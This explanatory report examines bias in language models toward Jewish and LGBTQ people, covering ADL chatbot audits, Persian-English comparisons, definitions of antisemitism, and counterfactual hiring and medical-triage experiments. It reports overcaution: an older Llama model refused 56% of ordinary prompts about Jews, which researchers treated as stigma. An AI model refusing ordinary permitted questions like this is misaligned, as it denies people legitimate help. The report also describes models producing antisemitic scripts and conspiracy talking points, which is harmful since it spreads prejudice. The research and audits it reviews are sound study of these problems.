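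Some replies were openly hostile. Models responded to what the ADL calls relatively straightforward prompts with scripts for YouTube characters who blamed "Jewish-controlled central banks" for economic collapses. Other replies summarised documents about Jewish control of finance without rebutting the theory or indicating that it was harmful.

Many of the ADL's test prompts invited harmful answers. Daniel Kelley, who directs the ADL's technology centre, told JNS that researchers asked models to summarise an article denying the Holocaust and to supply talking points for Holocaust denial. A model scored higher if it refused and explained why, and lower if it complied. Few average users would ask for such talking points, though the ADL describes its tests as reflecting how average users behave, "not bad actors".

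Two chatbots that behave very differently can get the same combined score. Suppose auditors ask each chatbot to summarise 100 antisemitic articles and write 100 antisemitic scripts. One adds a correction to every summary but writes every script. The other refuses every script but adds no corrections to its summaries. Both would score 50%, although the chatbot that writes the scripts is plainly more dangerous.

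### Refusals, and a misread study

Refusing a request for propaganda is different from refusing an ordinary question. The Hanover Institute for Public Policy's research review, *Do Large Language Models Have Racial Bias?* (2026), cites a 2024 study in which an older Llama model refused 56% of ordinary prompts about Jewish people, more than for any other religion tested. A newer, larger Llama model refused almost none. The study's researchers regarded the refusals as a form of stigma because they imply that the group is too sensitive to discuss. An audit that used only hostile prompts would miss this problem.

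According to a notice at the end of the review, a company called Piro distributes it on behalf of Havas Media Germany, which is acting for the Israeli government's advertising agency. Piro's filing with the US Department of Justice is dated August 2026. The institute describes its reports as data-driven and free of policy positions.

The Hanover Institute for Public Policy's most prominent figures are also misleading. It states that attempts to draw out antisemitic content succeeded 0% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 64% with GPT-4o and 76% with a small Llama model. The figures come from *Desert Camels and Oil Sheikhs* (Saeed and colleagues, 2024), which studied bias against Arabs and compared the treatment of Arabs and Westerners on eight subjects, including antisemitism. The percentages therefore appear to show how easily users could get a model to portray Arabs as antisemites, and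 are weak evidence of the model's hostility towards Jews.

### The same questions in Persian and English

The ADL's *AI Chatbots Consistently Fail to Identify and Reject Antisemitism in Persian* (July 2026) announced a comparison of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1. The full study, *Lost in Translation*, covers 800 replies from March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. The researchers asked each model each question ten times in each language. The study mentions eight questions, but 800 replies would require ten, and one of its examples is from a "Prompt 10".

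The researchers wrote questions that a user who had come across conspiracy theories might ask. One asked whether recent American behaviour towards Iran had been "Jewlike", a translation of a common Persian insult. In English, Gemini called the word an antisemitic trope. In Persian, it usually discussed national interests and strategy instead, though in one printed reply it noted that people use the word to describe bad moral qualities. When asked whether Donald Trump was a puppet of the Jews, Grok firmly rejected the idea in English. In Persian, it answered that Trump was not a puppet "in the strictest sense" and stressed the influence of Israel's government, though in some replies it also warned that the phrase had antisemitic associations.

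These are mostly failures to rebut or to identify a slur. The ADL plausibly suggests that they occur because English text contains far more writing that names and explains antisemitism, while Persian text more often repeats the tropes without comment. The study attributes the difference partly to its own "Western framework" for recognising antisemitism, which native Persian speakers reviewed.

Other differences were unrelated to attitudes to Jews. Persian replies often described the war as hypothetical, and ChatGPT gave nearly 300 links in English but none in Persian. The chatbots may have searched the web less often when asked in Persian, which would explain both differences. The study's summary credits Gemini with one reply that called the war hypothetical, but a table lists the same wording under Claude.

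The researchers give selected examples and general descriptions but no scores, so readers can't tell how large the gap was for each model. They used a Gemini model to translate the Persian replies, and a native speaker checked a random sample of 20 and some of the main examples. The contrast in the printed replies is too clear to be entirely due to translation errors, but smaller differences in tone are less certain.

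### Israel and the definition of antisemitism

In one Persian reply, Gemini wrote that whether Iran spreads antisemitism "depends on your definition", and then referred to the definition of the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA). The ADL presents the reply as an example of evasion. The reply is weak because Iranian officials have promoted Holocaust denial, which every serious definition of antisemitism covers. But the answers to many questions about Israel do depend on the definition.

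The IHRA definition of antisemitism, which the ADL supports, has 11 examples, most of which mention Israel. One is denying Jews the right to self-determination, for instance by claiming that Israel's existence is a racist endeavour. It adds that context matters, and that criticism of Israel similar to criticism of any other country is not antisemitic. Scholars who thought the examples too broad wrote the Jerusalem Declaration in 2021, which states that opposing Zionism or supporting a boycott of Israel is not antisemitic in itself. An American group published the Nexus Document around the same time. It also does not treat harsh criticism of Israel as antisemitic in itself, but it counts denying self-determination only to Jews as antisemitic.

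| Claim | IHRA | Jerusalem Declaration | Nexus |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Jews secretly control the banks." | antisemitic | antisemitic | antisemitic |
| "Jews everywhere are to blame for what Israel does." | antisemitic | antisemitic | antisemitic |
| "Israel's existence is a racist endeavour." | may be antisemitic, depending on context | not antisemitic in itself | antisemitic if it denies self-determination only to Jews |

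Suppose half of an audit's questions concern the claim that Jews control the banks, and the other half ask whether Israel's existence is racist. A chatbot rebuts every claim about the banks. On Israel, it explains why people disagree without calling either side prejudiced. An auditor who treated the IHRA example as a fixed rule might give these answers 50 out of 100, while one who followed the Jerusalem Declaration could give the same answers 100.

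Much of the bias the ADL reports concerns Israel. In its 2025 study, every model scored worse on statements about Israel than on statements about Jews, and the gap was largest for GPT and Claude. In its index, the models rebutted traditional accusations against Jews better than they rebutted anti-Zionist material. The ADL describes its anti-Zionist category as antisemitism that targets Zionists or Zionism, and Gizmodo says antisemitism and anti-Zionism are different.

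The three definitions do overlap in some cases, though. In one test, researchers showed the models a magazine cover claiming that Zionists were behind the attacks of 11 September. Kelley told JNS that in many cases the models supplied talking points for the claim. The claim repeats the old accusation of a secret Jewish plot, with "Zionists" in place of "Jews", and arguing for it is antisemitic under any of the three definitions. Auditors could handle the disputed cases by publishing results for each statement, so that readers who use another definition could calculate their own score.

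### Neutrality on gender identity

Parsons (2026), in *Revealed*, reports QueerAF's audit of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. QueerAF worked with Chloe Turner, who researches disinformation about trans people, and used a survey of its readers to write 168 questions about trans history, safety, policy, healthcare, personal experience and politics. Each chatbot answered each question once, giving 504 answers. In 94% of them, or about 474, the chatbot used at least one legal or medical term, such as the Gender Recognition Act, the National Health Service or clinical language.

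When asked why some people are transgender, all three chatbots described a mixture of biological and other causes, and ChatGPT added that being trans is generally not considered a choice or the result of poor parenting. The answers that Parsons quotes are not hostile, but Turner objects that their supposedly neutral style presents trans lives as something for courts and doctors to judge and leaves out what trans people know about themselves, which would make even an accurate answer one-sided.

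The 94% figure is weak evidence for this. Some questions were about healthcare and policy, and those are hard to answer without medical or legal terms. Long answers are also likely to contain at least one such term by chance. If each sentence had a 10% chance of including one, a five-sentence answer would contain at least one 41% of the time, and a 25-sentence answer 93% of the time. A better measure would be the share of each answer that discussed law or medicine. The researchers could also have asked matching questions about gay people or immigrants to test whether the framing was specific to trans people.

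Critics on the right object to chatbots for the opposite reason. In *Promoters of homosexuality insist AI censor ‘homophobia’ but allow ‘gay’ expression*, Segrest (2026) attacks LGBTQ advocates for what the headline presents as a double standard. The article's summary also mocks a warning against treating "woman" and "oestrogen" as equivalent as serving men who believe they are women.

The two requests in the headline are compatible, because a filter can block abuse of gay people and still allow them to write about their lives. The second request is for less censorship, since toxicity filters have often flagged harmless LGBTQ text. The charge of censorship is stronger if "homophobia" includes opinions. A chatbot that refused to explain a religious objection to same-sex marriage would be suppressing a view that many people hold, even if others find it hurtful. Men also produce oestrogen, and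 women produce much less of it after menopause, so there are medical reasons for a chatbot to keep the words "women" and "oestrogen" apart, whatever it says about trans women.

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. A model must be truthful, giving priority to historical accuracy and scientific inquiry and acknowledging uncertainty. It must also be ideologically neutral, meaning that it does not manipulate answers in favour of what the order calls "ideological dogmas such as" diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

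The order applies to models that agencies buy, so it does not directly regulate the output of public chatbots. Companies may still prefer to train one model for both markets. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to put the principles into contracts. The order applies until a president revokes it or a court blocks it.

The order's demand for historical accuracy should lead to the same answer on the Holocaust as the ADL's standard. But the order takes a side on gender identity. Its opening section lists "transgenderism" among the ideas it says distort AI models, and criticises a model for telling a user not to misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. An official applying that section could consider a chatbot ideological for calling a trans woman "she", while most LGBTQ organisations would consider it hostile for using "he". Avoiding pronouns would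 not satisfy everyone either, particularly if the chatbot used them for everybody else. No wording is neutral to both sides, so an audit of such answers has to state which position it treats as correct.

### A chatbot instructed to change people's minds

Language models can also reduce prejudice, at least when instructed to. The ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* describes an ADL-supported experiment that was preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their plan in advance. The participants were 1,224 American adults who believed at least one of six antisemitic conspiracy theories. Each described the belief and the evidence for it in their own words, and rated their confidence in the belief.

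The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of these conditions:

| Condition | What happened |
|---|---|
| Debunking | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instructed to reduce the belief, discussed it with the participant |
| Unrelated conversation | Claude discussed the benefits or costs of working from home |
| Warning only | A message stated that the belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, without arguing against it |

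Afterwards, the participants rated their confidence again. The debunking conversations reduced belief substantially more than the other conditions did, and the ADL describes the reduction as durable. More surprisingly, the conversations also improved attitudes towards Jews among participants who had started with an unfavourable view, although correcting a false belief need not affect a prejudice that may have caused it.

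The comparison conditions rule out two simple explanations. If a pleasant chat had just made people more agreeable, the conversation about working from home should have worked equally well. If people had just told the researchers what they thought they wanted to hear, the warning should have had a similar effect, because it made the researchers' opinion just as obvious. In earlier research on other conspiracy theories, the facts in the chatbot's replies accounted for most of the effect.

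Claude had instructions to argue, so the experiment does not show what a chatbot would do if a believer raised the same theory in an ordinary conversation. The participants had also agreed to take part in a study, whereas a committed antisemite could close the window. Still, the warning, which resembles a chatbot reply that only calls a claim antisemitic, was less effective than a discussion of the evidence. An audit that gives a top score for naming the prejudice may therefore reward a reply that does little to change the mind of the person who asked.

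## Experiments on medical, hiring and other decisions

A hospital can use a model's output to decide whether a patient needs a psychiatric assessment, or an employer to decide whether to call an applicant, without that person ever seeing it. Even reading the output may not reveal bias, because it may be only a number or a single word. Researchers therefore change one detail that signals the person's identity, keep the rest of the file the same, and compare the outcomes. They have found large differences for LGBTQ patients in some kinds of case and almost none in others, and some of the differences favour LGBTQ people. Much less is known about decisions on Jewish people.

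### The same file with one change

The method is older than language models. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes how social scientists have used "correspondence experiments" for at least fifty years to study discrimination in hiring and housing. They assume that two people who differ only in their group should receive similar decisions, and treat a difference as evidence of discrimination. An employer who received the same CV twice under two names might notice, but a model can assess both versions without any memory of the first. The result is:

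effect of the signal = average over all files of (share of runs approved with the signal − share of runs approved without it)

The tester runs each version several times because random sampling can change the model's answer. For example, a model might invite an applicant to interview in 5 of 10 runs when the CV mentions a synagogue choir, and in 6 of 10 when it mentions a church choir. The effect for that CV is −0.1, which could easily be chance. If the average over several hundred CVs were still −0.1, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

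A test that makes the model choose between two people also has to control for their order. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) asked 22 models to choose between pairs of CVs for 70 professions, then swapped the male and female names and asked again. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, but most also tended to choose the candidate listed first. If a tester always listed the gay applicant first, this tendency would look like a preference for gay people. The difference between men and women became negligible when the models scored each CV alone, which fits Bai and colleagues' finding that models show more bias when they make comparisons. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites an audit of hiring, lending and medical triage in which the effects of ties and order preferences were comparable in size to the demographic effects.

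Results also go out of date. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models released over three years on 24,024 pairs of applications each, asking them to answer "yes" or "no" to whether an applicant should get a telephone interview. Both racial and gender bias reversed direction between generations of models. An employer who replaces a model with its successor therefore can't rely on an audit of the old model.

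### How a file reveals identity

Removing names does not make a CV anonymous. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) used languages, hobbies, school activities and volunteering to signal ethnicity and gender in nameless CVs. One set of signals for a Tamil woman included cooking for food drives at a temple. Cooking for a synagogue's food drives could likewise signal that an applicant is Jewish.

The tester has to choose the comparison version carefully. These invented examples show one signal for each kind of file, with a version that changes as little else as possible:

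| Signal in the file | Likely inference | Comparison version |
|---|---|---|
| "they/them" after the name | non-binary | "she/her" or "he/him" after the name |
| A man's emergency contact is his husband | gay or bisexual | his wife |
| The surname Katz | Jewish | an equally common surname from a similar social background |
| Treasurer of a synagogue | Jewish | treasurer of a church |
| Organiser of a Pride network | LGBTQ or a supporter | organiser of another staff network |

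Comparing a synagogue treasurer with someone who has no voluntary post would mix the effect of religion with that of experience in handling money. Rozado found that adding "he/him" or "she/her" to a name slightly raised the odds of selection, so comparing a CV that lists "they/them" with one that lists no pronouns would likewise mix the effect of those particular pronouns with the effect of listing any.

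*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the measured bias can depend on how an experiment signals gender. The researchers turned 2,484 anonymous CVs into 12 versions each, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary, suggest jobs and write a short recommendation. Every model gave the male versions a higher average salary, by between 0.98% and 2.82%. But the CVs also described men and women differently, using words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When the researchers tested the two kinds of signal separately, the name, title and pronouns accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap in the cases where they had a detectable effect, and the descriptions accounted for the rest.

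A test that finds no difference between groups is informative only if the model detected the signal of group membership. In a check of 504 versions, four models identified the intended group in at least 98.5% of answers for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants. The figure was 48% for Native American applicants and 8% for white applicants, mostly because the models answered that the group could not be determined. A tester who used the surname Katz would need a similar check before concluding that a model treated Jewish applicants fairly.

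### Emergency patients with an LGBTQ label

The best-known medical experiment appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), researchers led by Mahmud Omar took 1,000 emergency department cases and gave each one 32 different patient backgrounds, keeping the clinical details identical. Nine models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations about how urgent each case was, which tests and treatment the patient needed, and whether to assess the patient's mental health.

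All nine models changed some of their recommendations depending on the person's background. The largest reported difference for LGBTQ people was in mental health. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups (a term that also includes intersex and asexual people) as for other groups.

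The researchers also compared the models' recommendations with physicians' judgement. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that the differences did not match what doctors would advise, and that models recommended some assessments that were not clinically needed. Neither university's account gives the rate at which doctors would have recommended an assessment, so the practical importance of a sixfold difference is unclear. If the appropriate rate were 2%, six times that rate would mean 12 patients in 100 being sent for an assessment, and if it were 10%, it would mean 60.

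*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 cases, 32 labels and a version without a label. GPT-5 recommended mental-health screening in 100% of cases for several LGBTQIA+ labels, compared with 41% to 73% for similar groups with GPT-4o. For those labels, GPT-5's recommendation did not depend on why the patient came to hospital. The gap between groups could still be small if GPT-5 also recommended screening for most patients without a label.

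It is debatable whether extra screening harms anyone. If transgender patients have depression more often than other patients, screening more of them will find some who need help. That is a reason to ask about mood, but it doesn't justify giving two people with the same symptoms different advice. An unnecessary referral takes time, and it can lead a doctor to treat a physical complaint as psychological. Some patients may stop seeking care. *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models* cites figures showing that 16% of LGBTQIA+ people report discrimination in healthcare and 18% avoid care for fear of mistreatment.

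### Other medical decisions

Researchers have since applied the same design to narrower problems. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 invented cases from a digestive clinic, and *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 invented emergency cases. *LLM-Guided Pain Management* covers 1,000 cases of acute pain, half of them in people with cancer. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model Clinical Trial Screening* tests whether models judge patients eligible for medical trials. All four compare patients with an identity label to the same patients without one.

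| Study | Models | Answers | Result compared with no label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levartovsky and colleagues (digestive complaints) | 10 | 136,000 | Odds of a mental-health referral 1.50 times as high for Black transgender women and 1.44 times for Black transgender men |
| Tessler and colleagues (dizziness) | 12 | 2,040,000 | Mental-health referrals 12.2 percentage points lower for Black transgender women |
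| *LLM-Guided Pain Management* | 10 | 3.4 million | More or stronger opioids recommended, in many cases, for LGBTQIA+ patients |
| *Clinical Trial Screening* | 9 | 5,324,400 | Eligibility 0.008 points lower for transgender women on a scale of 1 to 5, indistinguishable from zero |

An odds ratio of 1.50 is a much smaller effect than a sixfold difference. If a model referred 20% of unlabelled patients (odds of 0.25), an odds ratio of 1.50 would raise the referral rate to 27% (odds of 0.375). Low-income and unemployed patients also had odds about 1.5 times as high, so the effect was not specific to transgender people.

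The dizziness result goes in the opposite direction for the same label, which rules out the explanation that models always associate being transgender with mental illness and refer patients accordingly. The cases, complaints and sets of models all differed, so the cause of the reversal is unclear. Models could over-refer transgender patients in one clinic and under-refer them in another, and an average across the two might show no bias.

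The size of these differences seems to depend more on missing information than on the medical specialty. In the dizziness case, they shrank when the case included clearer diagnostic details. In the trial study, which gave each model written criteria to apply, eligibility ratings barely changed for most groups. But when the same models rated how well patients would stick to a treatment, which requires more guessing, they rated homeless patients much lower, by 0.595 points. A model with little evidence about a patient probably relies more on what it has learned about people with the same label.

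These experiments mostly state the patient's identity as a label. A real record might mention only a husband or a hormone prescription. A model might react less to such a hint, or it might react to the prescription for good medical reasons.

### Who goes first in the queue

In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations*, Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 and Llama 3 70B, to choose which of two patients should go first for eight kinds of appointment. They created 100 fictional patients and drew 100 pairs, each with one transgender and one cisgender person. They presented each pair twice, once in each order.

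When asked directly, every model answered that it would treat two such patients equally. In the queue, both OpenAI and both Gemini models put the transgender patient first significantly more often for HIV care, tests for other sexually transmitted infections, and mental-health care. Most models put the cisgender patient first for gynaecology and breast care, and nearly all did so for prostate tests. Results in Spanish were similar for the infection and mental-health services.

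The models' stated reasons may not be the real causes of their choices, but some contain clear errors. Llama put a cisgender woman ahead of a trans man for a scan of the womb and ovaries, on the grounds that hormones or surgery might have lowered the man's risk. Hirsch and colleagues point out that guidelines recommend cancer screening for transgender people who still have the relevant organs. GPT-4o chose a transgender patient for crisis care. Its stated reason was that transgender people often face particular mental-health difficulties, but it had no information about either person's crisis.

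The design probably exaggerates the bias that would occur in a real clinic. The models had only the patients' names, ages, sex assigned at birth and gender identity, and could not declare a tie. A clinic could decide by waiting time instead. When the researchers gave both patients equally urgent symptoms, the differences shrank but did not disappear. Asking the models for an explanation narrowed the differences for gynaecology and prostate tests but not for infections, and it increased the preference for transgender patients in mental-health care.

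### Hiring, sentencing and other files

*Once Upon a Team* (Parziale, Voria and colleagues, 2026) tested whether developers' pronouns, including less common ones, affect whether language models pick them for software teams. The researchers collected 1,000 real developer profiles from the code-sharing site GitHub and divided them into groups of ten. Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek Chat and GPT-4o-mini each chose six developers from every group ten times, making 3,000 team decisions in all. The researchers then estimated the effect of pronouns, adjusting for country, experience, education and other profile details.

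The models were less likely to choose developers who listed "she/her" and consistently favoured those who listed "he/they", a combination that some non-binary people use. That preference does not show how the models would treat someone who listed only "they/them".

Both results should be treated with caution because the profiles belonged to different people. If only a few developers listed "he/they", much of the preference for them could be due to unusually strong biographies. Running each group ten times does not solve this problem because the same people appear every time. Changing only the pronouns on each profile and repeating the choice would give much stronger evidence.

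Nobody appears to have published a hiring experiment that changes only whether an applicant seems Jewish. An older kind of test asks a model to suggest jobs for a person described only by identity, without a CV. In *Protected group bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2024), the suggestions for a "straight Jewish person" included accountant, while those for a "gay Jewish person" included organising events for LGBTQ and Jewish communities. Those for a gay Jewish woman included synagogue administrator. Suggesting accountancy repeats the association between Jews and money that *StereoTales* also found. The other two suggestions tie the job to the person's identity, which could steer someone away from ordinary jobs. These results don't show whether a model would reject a qualified Jewish engineer.

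Models may also favour Jewish or gay applicants. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which adding realistic context to a hiring prompt led models to favour Black and female candidates, with differences in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points. Safety training may lead models to compensate for prejudice they have learned to expect, but a result for one minority does not show whether models will favour or disfavour another.

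*Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?* reports that six models, across 3,236 criminal sentencing recommendations, gave heterosexual defendants longer sentences on average than LGBTQ defendants. The gap appeared mainly in scenarios where sexual orientation was relevant. Adding general legal principles to the prompt reduced the gap but did not eliminate it. None of the models' explanations mentioned sexual orientation.

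These results do not apply directly to decisions by lenders or landlords. A joint mortgage application from two men can reveal a relationship that one man's CV would not, and its income figures may reduce the influence of stereotypes. To test a loan program, an auditor would have to change the second applicant's name and title while keeping the incomes and debts the same.

Tests for bias in content moderation and asylum decisions need different comparisons. Moderation systems that wrongly flag reclaimed slurs already disadvantage LGBTQ users when a platform removes their posts, but those systems are reacting to the wording of the post. A counterfactual test of bias against the writer would keep the post the same and change the pronouns or religious symbol in the writer's profile. In an asylum case based on persecution for being gay, removing the applicant's sexuality would remove the claim.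 The tester would instead have to compare the case with an equally strong claim on other grounds, such as religion, and specialists would have to judge whether the two were equally strong.

### Whether biased text predicts biased decisions

Lin and Li caution that a model's word associations often diverge from its behaviour. A toxicity or stereotype score may therefore not identify the models that make unfair decisions. The best check is to measure both the scores and the decisions in the same models.

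Before the queue experiment, Hirsch and colleagues had their seven models sort pleasant and unpleasant words between "transgender" and "cisgender", and scored the results with the same formula as Bai and colleagues. The words covered eight subjects, from morality to legal trouble. Most scores showed a bias against transgender people, and the bias was most consistent for appearance, risk and truthfulness.

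Several models put transgender patients first in some queues. Specific stereotypes fit the models' decisions better than a general association with unpleasant words, which would suggest putting transgender patients last in every queue. A model that associates transgender people with risk might well send them first for an HIV test, and one that associates women's clinics with cisgender women might put a trans man second.

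The experiment doesn't establish how well one test predicts the other. Hirsch and colleagues report no correlation between the two sets of scores, and with only seven models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant. Neither score measures toxicity, and a model can make different decisions about different groups without using biased language. In the sentencing study, the sentences differed even though the explanations contained no biased language about sexual orientation.

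Keita and colleagues' salary experiment gives similar evidence for gender. When descriptions of men and women differed only in name, title and pronouns, three of four models acting as ordinary recruiters estimated higher salaries for men. The adjectives in the models' recommendations rarely changed significantly, so a reviewer who read only the recommendations would have missed the difference in pay.

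To use stereotype scores in place of decision tests, researchers would have to show across many models that a higher score goes with a larger gap in the same decision.

### From a percentage to people

A small difference in selection rates can affect many people when one program screens every applicant. Suppose 100,000 people apply to a large employer in a year, and 2,000 of their CVs mention voluntary work at a synagogue. The program selects 20% of the other applicants for interviews but only 17% of these 2,000, although they are equally qualified. As a result, 340 of them get an interview instead of 400. If the total number of interviews stays the same, the other 98,000 applicants gain those 60 places, which raises their selection rate only from 20% to 20.06%.

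An auditor could test the program by replacing "synagogue" with "church" in the same 2,000 CVs:

| | Selected with "synagogue" | Rejected with "synagogue" |
|---|---|---|
| Selected with "church" | 290 | 110 |
| Rejected with "church" | 50 | 1,550 |

The word changed the outcome in one direction for 110 applicants and in the other for 50, which gives the difference of 60. Comparing two versions of the same CV also makes the test more sensitive. The difference is (110 − 50) ÷ √(110 + 50), or 4.7, standard errors from zero. It would be only about 2.4 if the auditor had treated the versions as two unrelated groups of 2,000.

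Some of the 160 changes may not be due to the word. If the program samples its answers, running the "church" version twice would also change some decisions. Suppose a second identical run changed 50 decisions in each direction. Most of the 160 changes could then be random, but the net loss of 60 would remain. The auditor could show that the program gave synagogue volunteers about 60 fewer interviews because of the word, but could not tell which of the 110 rejected applicants had lost one for that reason.

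## From a hidden recommendation to harm

A program that gives slightly lower scores to job applicants who volunteer at a synagogue harms them only if recruiters act on the scores. In the best experiment on the question, people followed biased hiring advice closely, even when they had a low opinion of it. The applicants affected would rarely find out, because they aren't shown their scores and employers often have no record of who is LGBTQ or Jewish.

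### One application, from CV to refusal

Suppose Adam Katz applies for a job as a finance manager. His CV mentions that he is treasurer of his synagogue and helps run his company's Pride network. The employer uses a language model to summarise 1,000 applications, score each out of 100 and rank them. A recruiter then looks at the top 50. *BiasLab* (2026) describes similar uses of general-purpose models, including drafting the criteria for a job. The table uses invented details to show where bias could enter.

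| Stage | How bias can enter | What Adam sees | What the recruiter sees | What managers see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | The model adds "good cultural fit" to the requirements | The advertisement | The criteria | The criteria |
| Summary | "Manages a £60,000 budget" becomes "active in the Jewish community" | Nothing | Summaries of the top 50 | Nothing |
| Score | 78 instead of 80 | Nothing | Scores of the top 50 | Perhaps an average |
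| Ranking | 61st instead of 48th | Nothing | The top 50 | How many people got through |
| Sign-off | The recruiter approves the model's favourites | A standard refusal | The interview list | Numbers of interviews and hires |

Adam falls out of the top 50 before anyone reads his CV, so the recruiter can't notice that the summary left out his experience with money. An applicant who stays in the top 50 can lose out in the same way if the recruiter reads only the summary.

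A small difference in scores matters more when few applicants get through. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and the program lowers one group's scores by a tenth of a standard deviation. If half of the other applicants pass the cut-off, 46% of this group will pass, a relative loss of 8%. If only 5% of the others pass, about 4% of the group will, a relative loss of 19%.

Surveys give only poor estimates of how many applicants are never considered by a person. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports a newer survey, in which 73% of employers used AI in hiring decisions. Half said their tools automatically rejected "up to 50%" of applications before any human review, which could mean anything from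 almost none to half.

### How closely reviewers follow biased advice

Wilson and colleagues tested whether human reviewers correct a biased recommendation. They recruited 575 people in the United States through an online research service, and 528 provided usable data. Participants screened CVs for 16 jobs, half high-status and half low-status. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with equally good CVs. The fifth was plainly unqualified. Anyone who left him out had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

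Participants had no AI advice in the first round. In the other three, they saw recommendations that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had set the bias. Neutral advice recommended one candidate from each group, while severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. For moderately biased advice, the researchers used the rates at which three real language models had preferred white candidates, or reversed those rates. The table gives the results for high-status jobs.

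| AI advice | Advice favoured white candidates | Participants favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants followed severely biased advice about 90% of the time for high-status jobs and about 85% of the time for low-status ones. They resisted the severe bias slightly but reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor followed them to a large extent. When severely biased advice favoured non-white candidates for high-status jobs, it moved these participants' choices by about 45 percentage points.

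Neither participants' scores on an Implicit Association Test nor their stated beliefs about race helped predict their choices. A reviewer can therefore pass on a model's bias without sharing it, and probably without noticing it, since each participant saw severely biased advice only once.

The experiment may exaggerate how much recruiters defer to AI. The four good candidates were equally qualified by design, so following the advice was an easy way to choose between them, and nobody's job depended on the outcome. Recruiters might reject the advice if one candidate were clearly stronger. But a recruiter with hundreds of CVs may spend less than a minute on each, and so might rely on the advice more.

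The study included only male candidates and tested race, but not religion, sexual orientation or gender identity. Its results probably apply in part to Jewish and LGBTQ applicants, because a reviewer can follow a ranking without considering anyone's identity. But a reviewer might also favor or penalize an applicant for listing a Pride network on a CV, which could strengthen or weaken the effect of the advice.

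### When many employers use the same model

An applicant unfairly rejected by one employer can usually apply to others, but that helps less if the others use the same model. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposed that when decision-makers share components, the same people are more likely to be rejected everywhere. Language models make this sharing easy because two companies can sell different hiring products built on the same model.

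Suppose Adam applies to ten employers, each of which interviews 20% of other applicants but only 17% of synagogue volunteers. The table compares what happens when each employer decides separately with what happens when all ten use the same decision.

| | No interviews, other applicants | No interviews, synagogue volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent decisions | 10.7% | 15.5% |
| One decision copied ten times | 80% | 83% |

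Applicants average the same number of interviews in both rows, but when every employer copies one decision, a few applicants get all the interviews and most get none. The first row also shows that a small bias adds up if every employer has it, even when their decisions are otherwise unrelated.

The largest study of real decisions falls between the two rows. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used software from pymetrics, which scored people on how they played online games and did not use a language model. Of the applicants who tried for four positions, the software recommended rejecting 10% from all four. It rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so if the four decisions were independent, only about 3% of these applicants would be rejected from all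 four. Of those who tried for ten positions, it recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, which was also more than expected by chance.

Part of the cause is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad performance could affect many applications. Some applicants may also have been weaker candidates for all the jobs they wanted, and the researchers had no independent measure of ability. They compared the results with an earlier study in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. In that study, one company's rejection of an applicant was nearly independent of the other companies' decisions. But the economists had designed the CVs to be equally appealing, which removed the main reason different employers would reject the same person. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the pattern at pymetrics came from the shared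 software.

The researchers ran the game results of 939 people through 495 pymetrics models, and every person got a recommendation from at least 52. In a simulation of more realistic job searches, applicants had to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) disputes that sharing an algorithm necessarily excludes more people. If employers with the same ranking hire one after another, each takes the best remaining candidate, so someone the first employer passes over may be the next employer's top choice. The same number of people go without jobs, though they may be different people. The paper accepts that one algorithm is more likely to be biased against a group than many algorithms are to share that bias. But separate employers can exclude a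 group in other ways, for instance if each has its own reason for avoiding gay applicants.

This argument is strongest when employers have to fill their vacancies from the same pool of candidates. It is weaker when each employer interviews only people who score above a fixed mark, because the mark does not fall as stronger candidates find jobs.

### Why the harm is hard to detect

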